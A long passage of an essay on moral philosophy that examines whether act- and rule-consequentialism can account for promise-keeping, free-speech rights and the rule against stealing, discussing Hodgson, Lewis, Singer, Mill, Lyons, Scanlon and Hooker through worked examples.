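The son has good reasons to keep his word. His father trusted him, and it seems unfair to rely on the practice of promising when others are bound by it but exempt himself when nobody is looking. Neither reason is about how much good he would do. A consequentialist could let the son rank his own broken promise as a worse outcome than the loss to the hospital, but this would change the son's goal, and the ranking would not be based on the benefits of the practice.

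Rawls thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and that his account applied better to legal and law-like reasoning than to more complex moral arguments. Even if his account fully succeeded for promises, it would therefore be hard to extend to killing, since people can kill one another without any rules that define killing.

### Whether act-consequentialists could make promises

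Some act-consequentialists would accept that the son may break his promise and add that promises among the living are safe enough, because disappointing people does harm. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that they are not entitled to the second claim. He thought promising would be impossible in a society where everyone applied the act-utilitarian principle and knew that everyone else did, even if they were all fully rational and applied it correctly.

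In an example of David Lewis's, two act-utilitarians, whom we can call Ann and Ben, are in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. Suppose they produce 10 units of good if they press the same colour and nothing if they don't. If Ann thinks the probability that Ben will press red is p, pressing red has an expected value of 10p and pressing green has one of 10(1 − p). She should press red only if p is more than a half. Neither has any idea what the other will do, so each puts the probability that the other will press red at a half, and neither has a reason to choose one colour over the other.

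Ann now gets a message to Ben: "I promise to press red." Among ordinary people this would solve the problem. But Ann is an act-utilitarian, so the promise gives her more reason to press red only if it makes Ben more likely to press red. It does that only if Ben thinks it has made Ann more likely to press red. He knows that she will press red only if she expects him to, which depends on what he expects of her, and so on without end. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, describes this circle in general terms. The utility of the promised act depends on whether the other person expects it, which in turn depends on the act's utility. Hodgson concluded that the promise gives Ann no reason to act on it, and so gives Ben no reason to expect that she will. He made the same argument about telling the truth.

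Lewis replied in 1972. According to his abstract, reproduced on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumed that these utilitarians know only what his description of the example includes. They might also know that people like them tell the truth whenever it would be best for the listener to have a true belief, which is consistent with Hodgson's description. If Ben then puts the probability that Ann will press red at 0.9, pressing red is worth 9 to him and pressing green is worth 1, so he presses red. Ann can work this out and has every reason to press red too.

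Piper objects that this begs the question, because Hodgson asked how act-utilitarians could come to expect the truth from one another and Lewis simply supposed that they do. But Lewis needed only to show that the act-utilitarian principle is compatible with trust, and he did. The objection would be fair if he had set out to derive trust from the principle alone. If Ann and Ben both expect promises to be kept, each does best by acting on that expectation, but if neither expects it, neither has a reason to start. The principle doesn't determine which of these situations they are in. It also doesn't determine which side of the road people should drive on, yet well-meaning drivers still manage to avoid one another.

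Allan Gibbard, in a 1971 dissertation, thought that act-utilitarians could coordinate by precedent, as drivers do. In his example, two of them have agreed to play tennis, and each will go to the courts only if he thinks it likely enough that the other will. If they know that people in their society have usually kept such agreements, each can expect the other to come. If there is no such history, they can begin one, because keeping an agreement shows other people what to expect. Piper answers that without any expectations the players are not choosing just between going to the courts and staying at home, since they might equally walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand. This seems too strong. Each player knows that the other wants to do good, and that a game of tennis would do some good while a headstand would do very little. If they have said "courts at three" and both turn up, even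 by luck, they have some evidence about what will happen the next time they say it.

They may not have to depend on luck. In her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper credits Rawls with suggesting that people who converted to act-utilitarianism would remember the rules of the society they grew up in. She doubts that they could readopt those rules by express agreement. But they would hardly need an agreement if each remembered that people who said "I promise" usually kept their word, and knew that the others remembered it too.

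Precedent can also leave people with the worse of two arrangements. Suppose matching on red produces 10 units of good and matching on green only 6, but Ann and Ben have always pressed green. Each does best by pressing green again if the other will, so both act as act-consequentialism requires, and together they produce 4 fewer units than they could. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* discusses Donald Regan's 1980 proof that no traditional moral theory can guarantee that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, will produce the best results they can as a group. A promise to press red would get Ann and Ben the better result if they could trust it.

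Peter Singer, who also replied to Hodgson in 1972, thought that truthfulness could arise without precedent. *Summary* (2015), a set of teaching notes, explains and criticises his argument that a statement can usually be true in only one way but false in many. Suppose a stranger asks which of ten buses goes to the station, and has an even chance of believing the answer. If the speaker names the right bus, the stranger takes it half the time. If the speaker names a wrong one, the stranger reaches the station only one time in eighteen, because he must disbelieve the answer and then pick the right bus from the other nine. So the speaker should tell the truth, and a stranger who knows this should believe him.

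According to the notes, the advantage disappears when there are only two possible answers, because a stranger who disbelieves a lie then takes the right bus. This is correct, but people who had learned to believe one another about ten buses would presumably still do so about two. Piper complains that Singer's own examples of useful truth-telling depend on habits people already have, but the calculation about the ten buses does not depend on them.

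### What a promise would be worth

Hodgson's regress therefore fails to prove that act-consequentialists could not trust one another, though how much they could promise is a separate question. Singer proposed treating a promise as a true statement of what the speaker intends and strongly expects to do. Such a statement is enough for Ann and Ben, because once Ben believes that Ann will press red, she has no reason to do anything else.

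A promise of Singer's kind is less useful to Ed. Suppose he prepares for Ted's visit and will lose 50 units if Ted fails to come, in addition to the 1,000 that Ted's help is worth. Ted should then help Ed unless he could do more than 1,050 units of good elsewhere so, contrary to Hodgson, his promise has given him a new reason to come. But Ed knows that Ted will go to Belinda instead if he can do 1,051 units of good there. If this makes Ed prepare less, so that he stands to lose only 20, Ted should leave him for anything above 1,020. The more Ed protects himself against Ted's absence, the less reason Ted has to come. The *Summary* notes make the similar criticism that a promise of Singer's kind resembles a prediction, and that the listener's expectations would be less fixed than after an ordinary promise.

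Singer also argued that act-utilitarians would keep promises to support a useful practice. One kept promise does very little for a practice that millions of people take part in, so this reason is easily outweighed. Act-utilitarians might do better to train themselves to keep promises even when breaking them would do slightly more good. Hodgson argued that they would then have partly given up act-utilitarianism, since they would be forming habits of doing what they know it does not justify.

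That is true of act-utilitarianism as a decision procedure, but they could keep it as their criterion of rightness. The notes compare this to parental love. Loving parents will sometimes give their children a benefit that would have helped a stranger much more, but a utilitarian should still want parents to love their children. For the same reason, Hodgson's argument would not have refuted act-consequentialism even if it had shown that it would be better if people did not all use the theory to make decisions. Most act-consequentialists already believe that. By their criterion, though, Ted would still act wrongly in helping Ed.

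The deathbed promise has the weakest consequentialist support. Ted's promise binds him to the extent that Ed will suffer from having relied on it, but the father will be dead before anyone can disappoint him. An act-consequentialist son who was honest about his intentions could tell his father only that he now expected to give the house to his uncle, but would do something else if it looked even slightly better. His father could have expected that much without a promise.

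Act-consequentialists might not miss such promises much. J. L. Mackie argued in 1973, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, that promising would have only a limited role in an act-utilitarian society, because promises normally serve to help people with different aims reach a compromise. A father who cared only about the general good would be happy for the hospital to have the house, unless he trusted his own judgement more than his son's. Mackie's argument makes Hodgson's society look less bleak, but it doesn't help a real father, who wants to be sure that his brother will get the house.

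A son who is the only act-consequentialist in the family can still reassure his father, as long as his father doesn't know what he believes. Piper argues that act-utilitarians among ordinary people have to hide their convictions, because anyone who knew of them could work out when they would secretly exempt themselves from the rules. The son may even have a duty to make the promise. People ordinarily think of promising as optional, but Cholbi argues in *A plethora of promises* (2013) that utilitarians will often be obliged to make promises, for example whenever a mutually beneficial arrangement depends on one. He denies that they would be obliged to promise to do something that would otherwise be wrong. The deathbed promise looks like a counterexample, because it will comfort the father whether or not the son keeps it. If nothing else is at stake, act-consequentialism implies that the son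 should make the promise, let his father die reassured, and then give the house to the hospital.

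## The right to free speech

The dying father had a claim on his son because the son had given his word. Someone who wants to speak in public has a claim on every official in the country, though none of them has promised him anything. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill tried to account for such claims by the general good alone. He wrote that to have a right is "to have something which society ought to defend me in the possession of", and that he could give no reason why society ought to do so except general utility. He admitted that people feel more strongly about rights than those words suggest. He thought part of this feeling is an animal thirst for retaliation, but that the thirst is justified because rights protect people's security, and without security nobody can count on keeping any other good for longer than a moment.

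Mill also held that people call an act wrong only when they think the person who did it ought to be punished, whether by the law, other people's disapproval or his own conscience. Only some wrongs have a particular victim. A man who doesn't pay his debts wrongs his creditor, who has a right to be paid. A rich man who never gives to charity also does wrong, but no particular poor person can say that he owed her the money. This distinction helps answer the objection that when someone breaks a rule that is good for society, everybody has the same complaint. If an official stops a man from speaking, the whole town may lose by it, but the speaker is the one society ought to have defended.

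Linking wrongness to punishment might also allow an act to be wrong even when it does the most good on one occasion, because it may belong to a kind of act that people had better punish, or at least feel guilty about. The philosopher David Lyons read Mill as making wrongness depend on whether guilt and punishment are appropriate, and The Victorian Web's *Moral and Non-Moral Appraisals of Conduct* asks whether this gives utilitarians a new way to defend individual liberty. It does only if they consider whether to punish a whole kind of act. If they ask whether this one official should feel guilty, and her guilt would do no good, they must conclude that she did nothing wrong.

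### Rights that no law confers

Jeremy Bentham denied that people have rights independent of the law. He called natural rights "simple nonsense", and natural rights that no government could ever take away "nonsense upon stilts". L. W. Sumner reconstructs his reasoning in "Rights Denaturalized" (in Frey, ed., 1984). A right requires someone else to have a duty, a duty requires a law, and a law requires a lawgiver. Nobody enacted the laws of nature, so they cannot give anyone a duty or a right.

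Sumner thinks Bentham was wrong to insist on a lawgiver, since customs also create duties. But he thinks a better version of Bentham's argument against natural rights succeeds. A woman may have a right to a pension because she is seventy, but only where people accept and apply rules about pensions. Being human might give her a right to speak through similar rules, but a natural right is supposed to exist without them. A believer in natural rights could answer that some moral truths are basic, as the truths of arithmetic may be. He could also ask why pain can count against an act without a rule if a right can't exist without one. Sumner leaves open whether there are other kinds of moral facts, so he has not shown that the utilitarian's starting point is any more secure.

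Bentham accepted legal rights and argued for a free press on utilitarian grounds. Mill shared his utilitarian foundation. In a passage quoted in Rightspedia's *Millian Utilitarianism*, he declines to rely on "the idea of abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". But Mill defines a right by what society *ought* to defend, so a person may have a right to speak even where the law forbids it. Bentham would have said that this was only a reason to wish for the right, and that "hunger is not bread". *Utilitarianism and human rights* (Gibbard, 1984) reports that Bentham accepted that utilitarianism was incompatible with the rights of man, whereas Mill thought that a far-sighted utilitarian would support strong rights to individual freedom and democratic participation.

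### Mill's case for free discussion

Mill argued for a right to free speech in *On Liberty* (1859). He gave four reasons for never suppressing an opinion, and each depends on a claim about how people think and behave.

Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true. He observed that everyone admits to being fallible in general, but hardly anyone allows for it in a particular case. His example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the best ruler of his age but who persecuted the Christians. His argument rests on the empirical claims that wise and well-meaning people make serious mistakes about which opinions to suppress, and that open discussion corrects more mistakes than authority does. Mill thought persecutors had often succeeded in stamping out the truth, which makes their mistakes more harmful.

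Even a mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth. This argument assumes that on disputed questions, especially in politics, each side usually knows something the other doesn't, and that people seldom look for what they have missed until an opponent forces them to.

Mill's other two reasons apply even if the opinion is entirely false. People who never hear a true belief disputed forget the grounds for it and eventually forget what it means, so they keep reciting it but it no longer affects what they do. Both claims are plausible, but they give less direct support to a right to speak. Mill wished that teachers would supply objections where real opponents were lacking, and a school that did this well could preserve people's understanding of true beliefs without letting any particular dissenter speak.

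Speech can still cause harm. In *Mill on Liberty*, Jacobson argues that Mill believed in certain basic rights, including free speech, that partly make up a free society. Jacobson rejects the common interpretation that Mill protected only acts that cannot harm anyone without their consent. But the right has limits. In Mill's example, a newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

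### A lecture the town could do without

Suppose an official manages a town's public hall, and a man has booked it for a lecture against vaccination. She knows the subject well and is sure that he is wrong. She estimates that the lecture will do 9 units of good, because the audience will enjoy it and some of them will look up the evidence afterwards, and 10 units of harm, because a few parents will put off vaccinating their children. If she cancels the booking and says that a pipe has burst, nobody will suspect her, and the lecturer will give up. By her estimate, silencing him is one unit better than letting him speak.

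Mill's arguments affect her figures. She might be wrong about vaccines, though the risk is small on this subject. She has already counted the benefit of making people think about why they believe what they do. Her action will not make other speakers more timid, because they will never learn of it. If she has left out some indirect harm, we can make the lecture in the example slightly more damaging, just as Ross could always add a little to the good that breaking a promise would do. An act-consequentialist in her position should therefore report a burst pipe. But anyone who thinks the lecturer has a right to speak will think that one unit is far too little to override it.

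Lyons argued in "Utility and Rights" that utilitarians face this problem with even the most ordinary rights. Mintoff describes Lyons's example in *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?* Mary rents a house with a garage and a private driveway that only she may use. Late one night a neighbour parks there without asking, to save himself a long cold walk from the nearest legal space. He correctly expects to move the car before she needs to get out.

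Lyons assumed that the law giving Mary the driveway is a good one, on utilitarian and other grounds. He also thought that her right has moral force, meaning that it defeats some reasons that would otherwise be good enough. The driver of an emergency vehicle may block the driveway even if she refuses permission, but the neighbour may not do so just because his gain is slightly larger than her loss. A utilitarian cannot easily agree, because he judges both the law and the neighbour's parking by their effects, and the parking does more good than harm.

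Better laws would not remove the conflict. Mintoff points out that it is impractical for lawmakers to consider every situation in advance, so even the best laws will sometimes require acts that do less good than the alternatives. Laws that reward and punish also have to respond to what people did, or they would not influence anyone's behaviour, so they will sometimes impose a penalty that does no good in a particular case. Utility can therefore be an excellent reason to create a right without being a reason for anyone to respect it when infringing it would do more good.

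This objection is more general than the one about Rawls's sheriff, because it doesn't depend on whether a rule defines the act. A utilitarian could reply that the neighbour did nothing wrong. That isn't an outrageous claim about a driveway, but it is much harder to make about the lecture.

### Officials who feel sure

One reply is that the official should not trust her own estimate. Sumner (1989), in *The Moral Foundation of Rights*, treats moral rights as conventional rights that have a moral justification. A consequentialist can justify certain rights if people who want to do as much good as possible, but often misjudge how, will do better by committing themselves to respect those rights than by weighing each case. An official who has good reasons for this commitment can answer Lyons that she made it to guard against judgements like her belief that this lecture is an exception.

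Suppose that silencing a lecture does 1 unit of good when officials are right that it is harmful, but 20 units of harm when they are wrong, because they suppress a sound warning. An official who is right nine times out of ten will then do an average of 1.1 units of harm each time she silences a lecture (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20). She should leave speakers alone unless she is right more than twenty times out of twenty-one, and many people who feel certain are right less often than that.

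*Gibbard on Utilitarian Rights* (2006) quotes a passage in which Gibbard supposes that violating the core human rights usually does more harm than good. There may be exceptions, but even careful people will disagree about what they are. And if they did agree on a few, people may still find an unqualified principle more appealing than one with a list of exceptions, and so follow it more reliably. A utilitarian therefore has reason to strengthen her own and other people's commitment to the simple principle, and an official who has done this will not try to calculate the value of tonight's lecture.

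Recent work on Mill gives further reasons to distrust censors. In *Defense of Mill's Argument for the Practical Inseparability*, Jacobson uses modern research on cognitive bias to argue that a society cannot in practice suppress some opinions and leave the others free. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear: A Defense of the Darker Mill* draws on Mill's pessimism about human nature to argue for tolerating a good deal of false, demeaning and even hateful speech. Sumner applies his own theory to such speech in a book on Canadian law, reviewed in CBRA's *The Hateful and the Obscene*, where he tries to give the courts a principled way of deciding how far a right to free expression should extend. A consequentialist can let legislators and judges decide that question without leaving it to whoever controls a venue.

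These arguments make a good case for a strong legal right, and they protect the lecturer from an official who feels sure without good reason, but not from one whose confidence is justified. If she is right ninety-nine times out of a hundred, silencing him is worth 0.79 units on average, and the strategy that worked well for less reliable officials now gives worse results on average. Sumner can reply that hardly anyone is so reliable, and that those who think they are tend to be the worst judges, which makes infringements rare. But Lyons's neighbour reasoned soundly, and if the official does too, her consequentialism still implies that she ought to silence the lecturer.

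Gibbard's committed official would still let the lecture go ahead. Her character protects the lecturer, but by the act-consequentialist criterion she acts wrongly in letting him speak. Mintoff explores whether having good reason to adopt a commitment could also justify acting on it later. The idea is attractive, but the son at the deathbed also had good reason to commit himself, and an act-consequentialist will ask why that should matter when breaking the commitment would do more good.

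### Who gets to decide

T. M. Scanlon's "Rights, Goals, and Fairness" (1978, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992) offers a reply that depends less on officials making mistakes. Scanlon often criticised utilitarians, but he could not see how to justify rights except by the human interests they protect. He thought a right usually rests on three claims. For speech, these would be that officials with the power to silence people will use it to protect themselves and their opinions, that this would give them an unacceptable degree of control over everyone else, and that denying them the power will prevent much of that control.

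He distinguished two purposes a right can have, using the example of a village that limits each household to one bucket of water a day during a drought. Dudley knows there will be water left over and wants to take an extra bucket for the flowers in the public garden. If the limit exists only to make the water last, there is no reason to stop him. But if it also exists to give everybody an equal say over the water, Dudley would be making a decision that belongs to the whole village, even if he decides well.

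Scanlon thought that most rights serve to distribute control fairly. People disagree about what is good, and they care about making their own choices as well as about the right choice being made. The official's lie therefore does some harm even if nobody discovers it, because the lecturer loses control over whether he speaks and the townspeople lose control over what they hear. If the lost control is worth 5 units in all, the official miscalculated, and silencing the lecturer does 4 units less good than letting him speak. Because the value is in having the control, Scanlon does not have to assume that people already have a right to it. He does have to treat fairness as a good in itself, which most utilitarians would not.

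He also explains why she has to lie. He points out that a right often restricts the reasons for which someone may act, not just what she may do. For example, an official may close a hall because a pipe has burst, but not because of what a speaker will say there.

Scanlon's appeal to control protects the lecturer better than the other replies do, but its protection is limited. If the lecture would do 15 units of harm instead of 10, silencing him would again be better by one unit, even after counting the lost control. Scanlon accepts that rights can give way, and nobody should insist on one bucket each when the pump-house is on fire. But five extra units of harm from a lecture is much less serious than a fire, and most defenders of free speech would want the right to withstand it. Someone who simply added up control would also have to silence one lecturer to stop other officials from silencing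 five.

Scanlon would answer that the official should not be making this calculation. A right is justified by the value of having it, which can be quite different from what is lost in a single violation. A policeman may want to search a man who doesn't mind, but the man's right depends on how much it matters to be able to refuse. This distinction is sound, and it explains why nobody should give officials a power to silence speakers whenever they think it best. But it doesn't explain why a consequentialist official who could use such a power well, once and in secret, should be guided by the value of the right rather than by what is at stake on that occasion.

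A rule-consequentialist can explain it, because on his view the best rules determine what is wrong, regardless of the extra unit of good. Richard Brandt defended such a theory and wrote a paper to show that it escapes Lyons's objection. In *Comments on Professor Card's Critique*, he adds that Hare's form of utilitarianism does seem open to that objection. This is to be expected, since Hare tells people to respect rights in ordinary decisions but keeps the act-consequentialist criterion. On Brandt's theory, the official has a real duty to let the lecturer speak, if Brandt can justify judging the official's act by the best rules instead of by its consequences.

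In his chapter *Moral Rights*, Christopher Woodard (2019) tries to justify rights by arguing that people have reasons to take part in beneficial patterns of behaviour, and that rights consist of these reasons together with powers to change them. Officials leaving speakers alone is such a pattern, so the official has a reason to do her part even when her part adds no benefit. The lecturer can cancel that reason by giving up his booking, and nobody else in the town can. This helps to explain why silencing him would wrong him in particular. The reason also still applies when infringing the right would do more good, so it is the sort of reason Lyons said was missing.

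How strong this reason is remains an open question. In *Two Conceptions of Rights*, Brink (2024) describes one conception of rights as weighty considerations that often decide a question but can be outweighed, and Woodard's reasons seem to fit it. They would protect the lecturer if they outweigh one unit of good. An act-consequentialist may still deny that the official has any reason to join a pattern that will continue just as well without her. Woodard also considers whether rights of this kind would be too contingent. If officials as knowledgeable and honest as this one became common, a pattern in which they sometimes closed the hall might do more good, and the lecturer could lose his right to speak there.

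## The rule against stealing and Hooker's ideal moral code

Suppose Victor owns ten winter coats and his neighbour Rosa owns one thin one. She could take a coat from his hallway, and he would assume he had left it on a train. The coat would do her 10 units of good, and losing it would do him 9 units of harm. Act-consequentialists have to say that Rosa should take it, even if they hope her parents brought her up never to consider stealing. Rule-consequentialists can say that taking it would be wrong, because the best rules forbid stealing and those rules determine which acts are wrong.

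The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism traces the view to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide people when they frame general moral laws, but not in "the ordinary moral actions of our lives". This leaves open what makes one set of rules better than another. Philosophers have since changed their answer several times, usually because the previous answer had an implication they could not accept.

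### Obeying a rule, accepting it and teaching it

Early rule-consequentialists, including John Austin in 1832 and Brandt in 1959, compared rules by what would happen if people complied with them. This leaves out any effects of a rule that don't come from people's acts. For example, someone who knows that her neighbours accept a rule against stealing worries less about her property, even in a week when nobody would have stolen anything without the rule.

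A rule can also have bad side effects. Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* considers a rule that requires everyone always to do what is impartially best. People might comply with it perfectly, but only after training had made them care no more about their own children than about strangers. If people cannot feel strong affection for everyone, they would then care only weakly about anyone. Later versions of the theory therefore assess rules by what would happen if people accepted them, which means having the corresponding motives and dispositions as well as the beliefs. Hooker calls this internalising the rules.

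Children have to be taught to respect property, and the Stanford entry uses two codes to show how teaching affects which code is better. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, while code B is more complicated and demanding. We can imagine that A flatly prohibits stealing, whereas B has a long list of exceptions for needy takers and wealthy owners, and also requires people to give more away. Once people have accepted them, A is worth n and B is worth n + 5. But teaching A uses up 1 unit of value and teaching B uses up 7, which leaves A with n − 1 and B with n − 2. A is therefore better by one unit, and B would be better only if, once accepted, it did over 6 units more good than A.

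Nobody can measure these quantities, but complicated rules are hard to remember, and it is hard to get people to want to follow demanding ones. The best code will therefore probably be fairly short and leave people some room for their own lives, and so resemble ordinary morality much more than act-consequentialism.

It also matters who has to learn the code. Suppose a society has taught its members that taking things from a religious minority is not really stealing. Persuading the adults otherwise would be hard, and if that difficulty counted against a code, the best code for them might allow the thefts. Hooker avoids this by imagining that the code is taught to a new generation of children who have not yet learned any morality. But he doesn't explain who teaches them. If the teachers already accept the ideal code, we need to know how they came to accept it, and if they don't, the difficulty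 of overcoming their own upbringing has to be counted after all. Hooker lists this as one of the newer objections to his theory and does not try to answer it there.

### Uncertainty, and people who steal anyway

Suppose a society lets walkers pick fruit from unfenced orchards. Everyone reasonably expects this to be harmless, but the walkers spread a blight that nobody could have foreseen. If wrongness depended on which rules would actually have the best results, every walker who picked fruit would have acted wrongly without any way of knowing it. Hooker thinks it would be ridiculous to blame them and, like Mill, he ties wrongness closely to blame. He therefore judges codes by their expected good, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If two codes have equal expected good, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality, because large social changes tend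 to bring unpleasant surprises.

Imagining that everybody accepts the code raises a different problem. If people accepted the rule against stealing so completely that nobody ever stole, a rule about punishing thieves would be useless. It would still take time to teach, so the best code would leave it out, and people in the real world would have no guidance about what to do with thieves. Hooker therefore asks which code would be best if about 90 per cent of each new generation accepted it. He wants a figure high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough that the code needs rules for dealing with people who don't accept it.

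Michael Ridge objected that the figure is arbitrary, since Hooker could as easily have chosen 99 or 75 per cent. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2008), Hooker and Fletcher answer that this matters little if the rules the figure selects are plausible. They also criticise Ridge's alternative, which is to average a code's value over every level of acceptance. In a simplified version of their example, one code is worth 100 whether everyone, half the people or only 1 per cent accept it. Another is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at each of the other two levels. The second code has the higher average, 101 against 100, although it is worse at every level except full acceptance, which no society is likely to reach.

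This is a good reason not to average, but it doesn't make the 90 per cent figure any less arbitrary. Holly Smith added that the value of a code also depends on what the other tenth believe. A society will need far more police if they are professional thieves than if they merely have looser ideas about borrowing. Some recent rule-consequentialists drop the percentage and ask which code would be best to teach everyone, given that the lessons will work on some people and fail on others. This seems an improvement, because it lets them predict the level of acceptance instead of stipulating it.

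These changes also address what Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, calls the ideal world objection. Some rules would be excellent if everyone followed them but are very poor guides when others do not. Suppose a rule allows villagers to take only fallen wood from a shared forest, and all but one family are cutting down the trees. The forest will disappear even if that family keeps the rule, and keeping it will leave them cold. David Lyons thought it unfair to demand such sacrifices. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, reports Parfit's answer that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good at all. That would release the family from the rule about wood, but it would not release Rosa from the rule against stealing, since leaving the coat where it is does Victor 9 units of good.

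Hooker also gives some priority to people who are badly off. In one example, a code leaves 10,000 people with 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 people with 10 each, for a total of 1,010,000. Another gives the smaller group 8 each and the larger group 9, for a total of 980,000. If the well-being of the worse-off group counts double, the totals become 1,020,000 and 1,060,000, so the more equal code comes out higher. A theorist who weighted well-being this way would favour property rules that did more for people like Rosa, but those rules might still forbid her to steal.

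In a review of Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World*, Driver (2002) quotes the full version that results. In short, an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code that would have the highest expected value if the great majority of every new generation internalised it, after subtracting the burden of getting them to do so.

### Adding exceptions to the rule

Rosa might suggest that a better rule would forbid stealing except from people who have ten coats and will never miss one. If everyone followed her rule perfectly, the world would be slightly better than if everyone perfectly followed the simple rule against stealing. The same argument would support another exception for every other theft that did more good than harm, until the rule permitted exactly what act-consequentialism permits. Rule-consequentialism would then be a more complicated version of the theory it was meant to replace. Some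 critics reach the same conclusion more directly by arguing that the ideal code would contain a single rule, to do as much good as possible.

Both arguments assume that the best rules are the ones it would be best to obey perfectly. They fail if we compare rules by what would happen when people learned them. Suppose the code allows theft whenever it does more good than harm, and every year this exception leads to 100 thefts like Rosa's, each doing 1 unit of good. It also leads people to talk themselves into 20 other thefts, each doing 10 units of harm. The exception then does 100 units of good and 200 of harm a year, not counting the money people spend on better locks.

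Hooker makes a similar point about two ways of making decisions. One leads to 990 acts that do as much good as possible and 10 that are disastrous. The other leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly less than the best. The second may well do more good in total, even though it never leads to the best act.

This is a convincing answer to the charge of collapse. It relies on the same human weaknesses that lead act-consequentialists to recommend firm rules for everyday decisions, but it applies to more people. An act-consequentialist wants each person to have the habits that would do the most good in her case, and if Rosa is unusually honest with herself, those habits might include some careful stealing. A rule-consequentialist chooses one code for everybody, so good judgement does not exempt Rosa or the well-informed official who wanted to cancel the lecture.

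The best code will still include exceptions that are short, useful and hard to abuse, such as one that lets people take a neighbour's ladder to rescue a child from a fire. Most people already accept exceptions like this, so they are not a problem for the theory.

### Whether it is incoherent to forbid the best act

A rule-consequentialist who avoids collapse has to say that Rosa should leave the coat even though taking it would do more good. Many philosophers have found this incoherent. If the rule matters only because of the good it does, it seems odd to keep it when breaking it would do more. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, quotes Smart's complaint that if an act does not do the most good, the fact that acts of its kind usually do is no reason to perform it. Smart compared such reasoning to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers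 had been picked.

Hooker replies that rule-consequentialists don't need the overriding commitment to do as much good as possible that the objection assumes. His theory is that we should select rules by their consequences, and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that anyone should always do the most good. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* he describes a woman, Sue, whose basic moral motive is to do what she can defend impartially. She thinks she can defend acting on impartially justified rules, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of which rules those are. If Sue were in Rosa's position, she could leave the coat alone without acting against any of her own goals.

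Hooker also argues that act-consequentialists are in a more awkward position. They usually hold that people should blame someone if and only if doing so would have the best consequences, so in principle they might have to blame Rosa for following their own advice to leave the coat alone. He concedes that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive. The problem would not arise if the rules people should use to make decisions also determined which acts are wrong.

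Sue shows that a person can accept both of Hooker's claims without contradicting herself, but not why anyone should accept them. An older argument for rule-consequentialism is that the aim of morality is to produce good consequences, and people would produce the best ones by believing rule-consequentialism, so they should believe it. Hooker finds three weaknesses in this argument.

1. It is not settled that believing rule-consequentialism would have the best consequences, though he thinks there is a good case that it would.
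2. The argument starts by assuming that morality aims at good consequences, which is what non-consequentialists deny.
3. It confuses the theory that would be most useful to believe with the theory that is correct. A false theory might be very good for people.

The older argument would also undermine Hooker's reply to the charge of incoherence, because someone who began with the aim of producing the best consequences would have to explain why she no longer had that aim when she reached Victor's hallway.

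Hooker begins instead with moral convictions that people still hold after careful reflection, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, and looks for a principle that explains and impartially justifies them. He thinks rule-consequentialism does this better than its rivals. Act-consequentialism implies that murder is right whenever it would do even slightly more good than any alternative. Ross's theory gives better verdicts, but no deeper principle connects its several basic duties. Rule-consequentialism derives much the same duties from one principle.

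Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that this only replaces one problem with another. Hooker's theory is inconsistent if it treats good consequences as the only thing of ultimate value, and "desperately unmotivated as a form of consequentialism" if it doesn't. Card adds that an act gains no consequentialist value by agreeing with our moral convictions. That is true, but Hooker can reply that he uses the convictions as evidence for a theory and never claimed they add value to acts. Card's stronger point is that Hooker still gives a person who cares only about consequences no reason to leave the coat.

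Richard Arneson's *Sophisticated rule consequentialism* (2005) also develops the charge of incoherence. The Stanford entry cites Arneson as well for the objection that the theory makes the justification of rules depend on the wrong facts. This objection has force in Rosa's case. Part of Hooker's explanation of why she may not take Victor's coat is that a more permissive rule would take a lot of time and effort to teach to children. Victor would probably say that taking the coat was wrong because it was his. Hooker could agree, and say that ownership matters because of what property rules do for everyone, but it still seems strange for Victor's claim to depend on how hard a rule is to teach.

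Rajczi gives the most careful version of the objection. He accepts that Hooker has defeated the usual version, but asks what moral reason anyone would have to follow the rules if the theory were true. The theory selects rules by how much good they would do, which suggests that we should want more of that good. It is natural to think that such a good gives us reason to produce it, and more reason the more of it we can produce. If so, Rosa has more moral reason to take the coat than to leave it, even though the theory forbids it.

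A rule-consequentialist might instead try to ground the reason to follow the rule in the value of persons. Rajczi replies that if their value gives Rosa a reason to increase their well-being, she should take the coat after all. If it gives her a reason to respect what belongs to them, then it supports the rule against stealing directly, and it is only a coincidence that the rule would also do the most good. The remaining option is to say that people have decisive moral reason to follow the best rules and that nothing further explains why. Rajczi thinks this is coherent but leaves no answer to someone who asks why she should follow a rule because it would do good if everyone accepted it, when not everyone does. He concludes that the objection counts against the theory without refuting it, and that we have to weigh this problem against the problems with rival theories.

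Woodard is more hopeful. In a 2022 article he argues that a theory like Hooker's can supply an account of reasons if it recognises that some rules in the ideal code specify reasons and others have other functions. The rule against stealing could then make the fact that the coat is Victor's a reason for Rosa not to take it. That would be her reason if rule-consequentialism is true, and it is also the reason Victor would give. Rajczi could still ask why a rule should create a reason for Rosa just because it would be good for people to learn it.

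### A rule to prevent disaster

Critics have also accused rule-consequentialists of worshipping rules by following them even when the result would be terrible. Hooker imagines that someone must take his car without permission to reach a nuclear power station in time to prevent a disaster. A code that forbade this would be bad. He argues that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules.

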